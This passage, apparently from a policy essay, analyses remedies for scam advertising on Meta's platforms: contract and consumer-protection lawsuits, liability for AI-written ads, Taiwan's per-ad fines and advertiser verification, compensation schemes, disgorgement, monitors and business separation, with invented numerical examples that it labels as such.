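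That last fear seems exaggerated, because the promise covers only misconduct that Meta has learned about. But this limit again raises the problem of what a company with automated reviews can be said to have learned.

White's ruling is now before the Ninth Circuit. In September 2026, Meta argued that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). The users argue that Meta made enforceable promises and knowingly kept scammers for profit (Dinzeo, *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*, 2026). Consumer groups supported the users in NCLC's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), arguing that Meta's terms and Community Standards show it intended to be bound.

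On October 30, the Ninth Circuit rejected a contract claim by a Canadian news site whose Facebook account Meta had canceled. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the court treated the cancellation as a publisher's decision, which Section 230 protects. If the users win Calise, Meta could owe damages for leaving known scams up but not for closing an account. In the threshold formula, that would raise the cost of running a fraudulent ad without raising the cost of blocking an honest customer, so Meta should block more.

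Meta could escape by rewriting the sentence, probably at little cost, since few people read the terms.

### Lawsuits by governments and a consumer group

Four public-interest lawsuits over scam ads rely instead on consumer protection laws, mostly by accusing Meta of misleading people about how hard it fights scams. They draw on the Reuters reports about Meta's internal documents. Everything in the last column is an allegation.

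| Plaintiff | Filed | Law | Main allegation about scam ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Virgin Islands | December 2025 | Two territorial consumer laws | Meta deliberately profits from them |
| Consumer Federation of America | April 2026 | District of Columbia consumer law | Meta misleads users about their safety |
| Santa Clara County | May 2026 | California false advertising and unfair competition laws | Meta misleads the public and helps to create scam ads |
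| Rhode Island | October 2026 | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Meta misleads the public and helps to create scam ads |

The Virgin Islands case covers harm to children as well as fraud. The territory's attorney general accuses Meta of exposing users to fraud "knowingly and intentionally" to increase engagement and revenue, according to Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). The Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* adds that Meta allegedly made public promises about safety and privately decided not to keep them.

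The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) points out that the District's law prohibits deceptive practices whether or not they deceive anyone. That avoids the difficulty Tushnet raised about victims who believed a ridiculous ad. The federation seeks damages for Facebook users in the District and an order requiring Meta to change its practices.

In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss that case. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that users agreed to settle disputes in California, and that the case is really about which third-party ads Meta should have removed, so Section 230 applies however the plaintiff describes it. Meta also cites its own published warnings that "our enforcement isn't perfect". Ben Winters, writing for the federation, objects that the agreement sits behind a link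 beside a tiny box on the sign-up page. The federation opposed the motion in July, telling the court that sweeping immunity "is not the law", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Faces 'Scam Ads' Suit* notes a recent precedent that favors Meta, in which a federal judge in Maryland threw out a man's case over ads for counterfeits in 2025.

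In its motion, Meta stresses that the federation doesn't accuse it of creating any of the ads or making them more deceptive. Santa Clara County does make that accusation, which gives it another way around Section 230 if a judge accepts Meta's argument about publishing. The county says Advantage+ writes up to five versions of a text and headline. It cites Meta's statement in late 2024 that over a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make more than 15 million ads in a month. It also quotes Meta's terms for these tools, in which Meta warns that the output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading". Meta allegedly uses the same terms to disclaim responsibility for the output while claiming ownership of it.

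The ownership claim is embarrassing for Meta, which tells courts that its advertisers create the ads, though owning a text doesn't prove authorship. The warning about misleading output helps the county more, because it suggests that Meta foresaw the problem. However, Horwitz's test is the county's only example of Advantage+ making a dubious ad more misleading.

Rhode Island was the first state to bring such a case. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, accuses Meta of giving scammers "design assistance", targeting and analytics, and of using its data to help them find vulnerable people. According to Stanciuc, the state also alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. One ad, which promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days, ran in more than 2,000 versions. This shows how easy it has become to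 vary an ad, but it doesn't establish whose software made the versions.

Rhode Island wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads, and a monitor to supervise the company. Meta called the lawsuit "unfounded" and accused the attorney general of refusing to discuss the company's efforts against scams (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

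### Safer writing tools or separate ones

If courts generally adopted the distinction between Bouck and Suddeth, a platform would be liable for writing scam ads but not for choosing who sees them. Meta could then avoid this liability by no longer writing ads and still keep nearly all the revenue, which comes from choosing who sees them.

Suppose a writing tool increases a platform's ad revenue by $100 million a year, and scams written with it cost the platform $60 million in damages and legal fees. For $20 million, including revenue lost from rejected scammers, the platform could check what the tool writes and avoid 80% of those costs. Or it could withdraw the tool, in which case advertisers would write their ads with outside chatbots and the platform would keep part of the extra revenue. (All these figures are invented.)

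| Platform's choice | Extra ad revenue | Cost of checks | Damages and legal fees | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool as it is | $100 million | $0 | $60 million | $40 million |
| Keep it and check its output | $100 million | $20 million | $12 million | $68 million |
| Withdraw it and keep half the extra revenue | $50 million | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| Withdraw it and keep 80% of the extra revenue | $80 million | $0 | $0 | $80 million |

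Liability for ads written with a platform's own AI tool makes the platform more careful only if outside chatbots are a poor substitute for that tool. If they are a good substitute, the platform withdraws the tool and runs the same scam ads, written with outside chatbots instead. The victims gain nothing unless those chatbots are stricter. An outside chatbot's developer might also be liable for the generated text, but the developer wouldn't see whether the ad ran, so its knowledge of the fraud would be hard to prove.

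Meta probably couldn't replace its tool so easily. An outside chatbot can write a hundred versions of an ad, but it doesn't have Meta's data on which version each user will click. Zuckerberg has spoken of generating "like, 4,000 different versions" of an ad and testing them to find the best. Meta has built a growing business on generating and testing ads this way, so it has good reason to make the tool safer before it considers giving it up.

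One inexpensive precaution would be to let the tool rearrange and shorten an advertiser's claims but not add any. Horwitz's ad would then have remained a dubious question, without the claim of a "proven system". Meta could also more easily argue that the illegal part came from the advertiser. This wouldn't be a complete defense, because Pitts and Seeborg both thought that mixing and optimizing an advertiser's own material might be enough. If judges treat light editing the same as inventing new claims, the precaution gives a platform less legal benefit.

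A platform may want to take precautions even if it expects to win eventually. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 10, 2026), a case about allegedly addictive social media, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a federal case dismissed on that ground must therefore usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. In *Calise*, the trial judge gave Meta permission to ask for an earlier appeal, but a company can't count on that.

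In the meantime, the plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents. For an AI writing tool, these could include the scammer's instructions, the tool's output and the finished ad's fraud score. Such records would settle what the Bouck plaintiffs never got the chance to prove. They would also help a platform find and fix the tool's failures, but one mainly worried about lawsuits might prefer not to collect them.

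## Fines, advertiser verification and separation of businesses

Private lawsuits are one way to make misuse more expensive for a company. Governments can also fine it, require it to verify advertisers' identities, charge it for victims' losses, or force it to sell one of the conflicting businesses. These remedies address different premises of the argument, and only a few have a track record.

### Penalties compared with revenue

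Fines target premise 2, that stricter enforcement would cost the company more than it saves. Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while the riskiest of those ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In a letter urging the FTC to act against Meta, Consumer Reports (2025) called a fine of that size "irresponsibly weak".

The size of the fine needed depends on how much Meta would lose by removing the ads. Suppose a regulator brings one case every three years and has an even chance of winning. To cancel out $7 billion a year in scam revenue, it would have to fine Meta $42 billion each time it won. But if honest advertisers replaced five sixths of that revenue, as in the earlier invented auction, Meta would lose only about $1.2 billion a year, and a $7 billion fine would be enough.

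Meta has recently faced penalties of this size, though not for scam ads:

| Penalty | Amount | For scam ads? |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta's staff expected | Up to $1 billion | Yes |
| Taiwan's fines in 2025 | About $590,000 | Yes |
| Maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act | About $12 billion | Yes, if the Commission confirms its findings |
| Settlement with US states, August 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion | No |
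| New Mexico court ruling, October 2026 | $25 billion | No |

The settlement resolves claims that Meta designed Instagram to be addictive, harmed young users and misled the public about safety. It also covers the sharing of users' data with companies such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) doesn't mention scam ads. Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads two months later. The New Mexico penalty was for misleading consumers about privacy. Meta plans to appeal, according to *史上罕見天價罰款！Meta遭判賠250億美元 法官揭違法內幕*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN.

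Neither case determines how much Meta would have to pay over scam ads. But the states suing Meta over them also accuse it of misleading consumers, so the $1 billion estimate now looks low.

A fine also has to depend on how much misuse the company allows. If Meta expects to pay $5 billion whether it shows one billion scam ads or two, the fine gives it no reason to remove the second billion. Under the Digital Services Act, the fine depends on the gravity, recurrence and duration of the violation, so Meta should be able to reduce it by policing ads more strictly, but it can't easily calculate by how much. Taiwan made the calculation much simpler by threatening a fine for each scam ad.

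### Taiwan's fine for each ad

Before Taiwan tightened regulation, Meta's staff calculated that 18% of its advertising there, worth about $342 million a year, broke the company's rules on false advertising or banned products. The Reuters series on the Pulitzer Prizes website reports that a 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and that Meta asked for and got more time but still didn't satisfy regulators. In 2024 they demanded that Meta verify every advertiser and said each unverified scam ad would cost it $180,000.

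Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied by hurrying to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

Fines of $180,000 each for about 10,600 ads would have used up a year's revenue. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Fines for one in a thousand of those would have exceeded a year's revenue.

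This is the clearest evidence that raising Meta's exposure changes its enforcement, because Meta's staff wrote down the calculation. The fines may not have been the only reason for the change, though. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, an article by the Taiwanese law firm Winkler Partners, notes that the government can also slow down or block a platform that commits serious violations.

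The fines Taiwan went on to impose were much smaller. The first, in May 2025, was about $17,000 for each of two ads. The second was for failing to disclose who had sponsored 23 ads, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported a total of $501,639, or about $22,000 per ad. All of Taiwan's fines on Meta in 2025 totaled less than 0.2% of the $342 million.

Taiwanese opposition legislators think the government has been too lenient, though fines would also be small if the threat had worked. They calculated that fines averaged NT$31,000 (about $1,000) per case, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. In August 2026 the ministry imposed two larger fines on Meta of NT$5 million (about $150,000) each, one for failing to act properly on suspected scam ads and the other over the duty to disclose AI-generated or deepfaked images of people. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than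 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* (2026).

### How much fraud verification stopped

In Meta's own tests, advertiser verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that its stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%.

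Both could be right, because Meta measured the immediate effect of one policy on scam ads in general, while the ministry measured the effect of a year of stricter regulation on two kinds of scam. During that year Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a website where citizens could report them. We can't tell how much of the larger fall came from verification without knowing how the ministry counted.

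Another of Meta's findings makes the 29% plausible. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. This could mean that their ads were twice as likely to break the rules. If so, and if they placed 45% of ads, the same as unverified advertisers' share of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, verification could cut problematic ads by 31% by bringing their violation rate down to that of verified advertisers. Most problematic ads would remain because verified advertisers also break the rules.

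Some of the fraud also moved abroad. Many scammers target several countries with the same ad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would be too.

Horwitz's test ads illustrate this. Meta's system wouldn't let him target Taiwan or Singapore, but it ran the ads elsewhere.

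The Taiwanese results therefore overstate how much one country's rule reduces fraud worldwide. They also understate what a worldwide rule would cost Meta, because Meta could no longer show the blocked ads in other countries. Its willingness to comply in Taiwan is thus weak evidence that it would accept universal verification as readily.

Taiwan's approach resembles one that works in Khan and Wright's model. In the model, fines based on a fixed rule don't produce the best level of effort from a platform, but a rule that tightens after a harmful event can, because the platform does more than the current rule requires in order to avoid triggering a stricter one. This works only if the regulator overreacts, demanding more effort after the event than would be ideal. Taiwan may have overreacted in this way when it extended verification from financial advertisers to all advertisers, including florists.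 But regulators can't easily judge how far to go, because the platform knows much better than they do what enforcement costs it.

### What universal verification would cost Meta

Meta's staff estimated that the company could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. They also estimated the cost of doing so everywhere, and what Meta might have to pay if Europe and Britain made it liable for scam losses:

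| Item | Meta's estimate | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing universal verification | About $2 billion | Probably mostly a one-time cost, plus checks on new advertisers |
| Revenue lost from unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8% of the total, or $7.9 billion at 2024 revenue | Yes, unless other advertisers replace it |
| Liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion | Reuters doesn't give the period |

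The lost revenue matters more than the cost of the checks. Unverified advertisers brought in 45% of revenue in 2024, so a loss of 4.8% of revenue means Meta expected to keep about nine tenths of what they spent. Some of the lost spending would have come from fraudsters, whose money the policy is meant to turn away. Meta's managers also worried that if every advertiser had to be verified, fewer businesses would pay for a program that charges up to $349.99 a month for a verified badge and other services.

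Verification would remove only part of a $9.3 billion liability. If it reduced scam losses by 29%, Meta would save at most $2.7 billion, much less than the $7.9 billion of lost revenue, so the liability would not have made verification worthwhile.

The comparison changes if Meta verifies advertisers only where it is liable. Suppose Europe and Britain account for a quarter of both costs, and the $9.3 billion is an annual figure. Verification there would cost about $2.5 billion in the first year and $2 billion a year after that, less than the $2.7 billion saved. Meta would then have a reason to protect Europeans and let scammers advertise elsewhere.

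In November 2024, Meta's staff discussed adopting universal advertiser verification voluntarily so that the company could set its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then canceled it because the leadership changed its mind. Meta instead adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Meta promised to verify more advertisers after Reuters published the documents.

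### The limits of an identity check

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. Fraudsters can evade it. A consultancy Meta hired found that they use fake or stolen accounts, and AI-generated documents in case Meta checks their identity. They can also rent an account from an agency, as Horwitz did for $30 or less, and checking the agency's identity would not have identified him. Taiwan tries to close this gap by requiring platforms to verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad.

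Google's experience also supports Stone. It had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025, yet according to the ministry, it suspended over 24.9 million accounts that year and blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads. Those figures cover all kinds of violations worldwide, and many of the accounts may never have shown anyone an ad. Still, Google clearly has to look for bad ads even after verifying most of its advertisers.

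Verification may help mainly by making bans last longer. Without it, a fraudster whom Meta bans can open another account with a new name and email address instead of needing another person's identity. Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that such checks are "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", and noted that Google's policy was raising regulators' expectations. They also consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google. It would have charged at least $20 per advertiser, which one document describes as too expensive, but Stone said that Meta rejected the company because its process was too slow.

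Google hasn't always supported stricter rules, though. In 2025 Meta's staff helped Hong Kong's regulators write a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist wrote that the regulators had relaxed language that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Google also signed the charter. The lobbyist called this a "united front", but Google said it acted independently because it thought the charter would help its customers.

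### Paying for victims' losses

A platform that has to compensate victims bears a cost that grows with the harm, which attacks premise 2 more precisely than an occasional fine. Governments differ on who should pay:

| Place | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The platform, jointly with the advertiser | The platform fails to remove a reported ad within 24 hours or to meet related duties |
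| European Union (not yet in force) | The bank, which can recover the money from the platform | The platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it |
| Britain | Banks, up to £85,000 per case | A fraudster tricked the customer into making a payment |
| Australia | Banks, telecom companies or platforms, once the government designates their industry | The company failed in its duty to prevent scams |
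| Singapore | Banks and telecom companies | They failed in specified duties and a phishing scam succeeded |

Britain's scheme began in October 2024 and Singapore's in December 2024, and Australia passed its law in 2025. The platform that sold the ad doesn't pay under the British and Singaporean schemes, so the compensation doesn't change its incentives. Binar notes in a guide to the European rules that they have no equivalent of the British cap.

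Under the European rules, the bank must refund customers in certain cases, such as when a fraudster impersonated the bank. A platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it must then compensate the bank (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and a parliamentary committee approved the text on May 5, 2026 (MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026)). The consulting firm Ecovis expected the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, or early 2028 at the soonest (Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026)).

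One advantage of this arrangement is that the bank makes the claim. Unlike most individual victims, a bank that has refunded thousands of customers can afford to fight Meta in court. It can also see when many of its customers are sending money to the same account.

The weakness is that the platform isn't liable until somebody reports the fraud. Suppose the invented investment fund takes $40,000 from 20 people, and 15 of them have paid before a bank reports the ad. If the platform removes it immediately, it owes nothing for their $30,000. It has a good reason to act on the report, since the other five stand to lose $10,000, but no new reason to look for the next fake fund. Such a rule also rewards a platform for making fraud difficult to report. (The European Commission wants Meta to make scam ads easier to report and to exchange warnings with banks.)

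Meta leaves suspicious ads from its main Chinese agencies running until a person has reviewed them, which can take days. According to one Meta document, this delay gives scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

If platforms were liable for scam ads even when nobody had reported them, they would have a reason to look for them. Khan and Wright describe earlier research on oil spills, which found that a company takes the right amount of care if it always pays for its spills, but only when the authorities can tell whose oil it is. Disinformation doesn't meet that condition because nobody can trace a riot to one post. Scam ads come closer, since the platform's records show who clicked on the ad and the bank's records show who sent money.

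### Lawful advertisers blocked by mistake

Fines and liability can both make a platform block too many honest advertisers, because they raise the cost of running a fraudulent ad in the threshold formula. Taiwan's law also lowers the cost of blocking an honest advertiser, since a platform that suspends an account to comply with the law doesn't owe damages for a mistaken suspension. In an earlier example, removing that cost lowered the threshold from 25% to 10%. Nine out of ten advertisers blocked right at the 10% threshold are honest.

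Whether that is too strict depends on how much the fraud would take. Suppose a platform blocks 1,000 advertisers, each with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and each wrongful block costs an honest business $500. The 900 honest businesses lose $450,000. If each of the 100 fraudsters would have taken $40,000, the blocks prevent $4 million of losses and are well worth it. If each would have taken $1,000 by selling fake handbags, they prevent only $100,000. (All these figures are invented.)

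Platforms do block legitimate users by mistake. In June 2026 Meta wrongly suspended many social media accounts in Taiwan and promised to find and restore them. Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026) reports that it had restored nearly 90% by June 17. The suspensions didn't result from the rules on advertisers, so they don't establish that those rules cause overblocking, but they show that a platform can reverse many mistakes quickly when a government ministry asks it to. Small shops need an appeal process that works without a ministry's help, and a platform would have more reason to provide one if it had to compensate advertisers it wrongly blocked.

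### Repaying the revenue from misuse

Courts can order a company to give up what it earned from misuse, which targets premise 1. Consumer Reports cites Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account without adequate safeguards against fraud. In 2009 a court shut it down and made its operators give up their gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made such orders harder for the FTC to obtain, but states can still seek them under their own laws, as Rhode Island is doing.

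Repayment is fair, but it is a weak deterrent on its own. If Meta has an even chance of having to repay $1 of scam revenue, it can expect to keep 50 cents. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would only break even. Under the threshold formula, a company never gains by blocking an ad if repayment is its only cost. A court would have to take 20 times the revenue to bring the threshold down to 10%, assuming an even chance of being caught and no cost from wrongful blocks.

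Someone also has to work out how much the company earned. The best figures on Meta's scam revenue come from its own staff, and a company that expects to repay the amount its staff estimate may tell them to stop estimating it. A court could reduce that temptation by using a high default figure when a company has no credible estimate of its own.

### Enforcement teams without revenue targets

A company could instead keep revenue out of its enforcement decisions, which addresses premise 3. Meta would have to abolish the guardrail of 0.15% of revenue and stop checking with the ad-growth staff before closing big accounts. No AI developer has published a test of such a change. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Indian rating agencies favored their consulting clients even though they kept their consultants in separate subsidiaries.

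Even if the team were independent, senior managers would still make the biggest decisions. An independent team at Meta could have closed more Chinese accounts, but it couldn't have committed the company to spending $2 billion on verification or hiring more reviewers.

A team that is blamed for every scam but not for lost sales might block far too many advertisers. One solution is to limit the team's mistakes instead of the revenue it loses. For example, the company could require that no more than one ban in twenty be wrongful, and have someone outside the team recheck a random sample of bans. That would protect honest advertisers, whereas a revenue guardrail also protects fraudsters and gives the most protection to the advertisers who spend the most.

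### Auditors and court-appointed monitors

An outside monitor addresses premise 3 by making it harder for a company to prioritize revenue in secret. Meta's settlement with the states requires an independent auditor and the states to check regularly that Meta has introduced its new child-safety features and that they work. Rhode Island wants a monitor for scam ads, and a court has imposed one on Google's advertising exchange. It's too early to know whether any of these monitors will change much.

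A company can mislead a monitor. Meta's staff cleaned up the results of the Ad Library searches that Japanese regulators ran, then compiled lists of words meant to "mimic what regulators may search for" in other countries. A monitor who drew a random sample of all the ads that users had seen would be much harder to fool, but would need access to Meta's internal systems.

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the issuer of the bond it rates. A court or regulator could instead choose the auditor and send the company the bill.

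### Splitting the model from the advertising business

Forced separation is the only remedy aimed directly at premise 4, that a developer without the extra layer would enforce more strictly, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Neither the American judge nor the European Commission has ordered a breakup of Google's advertising business. They were not considering whether separation would make an AI model safer, and no regulator has tried separation for that purpose.

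If Meta had to sell its AI business, the new owner would have less reason to let its model write scam ads, but Meta's advertising business would still earn as much from them. In the earlier example of the fake fund, one company would earn the same $20 from the chatbot and another would earn the same $10,000 from the ad auction.

Separating the businesses might achieve more in the case of Grok and X, because an independent X would have been freer to disconnect Grok. But X might just as easily have kept Grok because it attracted so much attention.

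A less drastic option is to let the company keep both businesses but take some decisions away from it. The new European payment rules do this for financial advertising. Large platforms may advertise financial services in a member state only if the provider is authorized there and shows the platform evidence of it (Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025)). The platform no longer has to estimate the chance that an investment fund is fraudulent, or weigh that against the fund's advertising budget, because a financial regulator has already decided whether the fund may operate. The invented fund would fail this test unless it stole the identity of an authorized firm, which is a common trick. The approach also works only in licensed industries, so it doesn't cover sellers of handbags or concert tickets.
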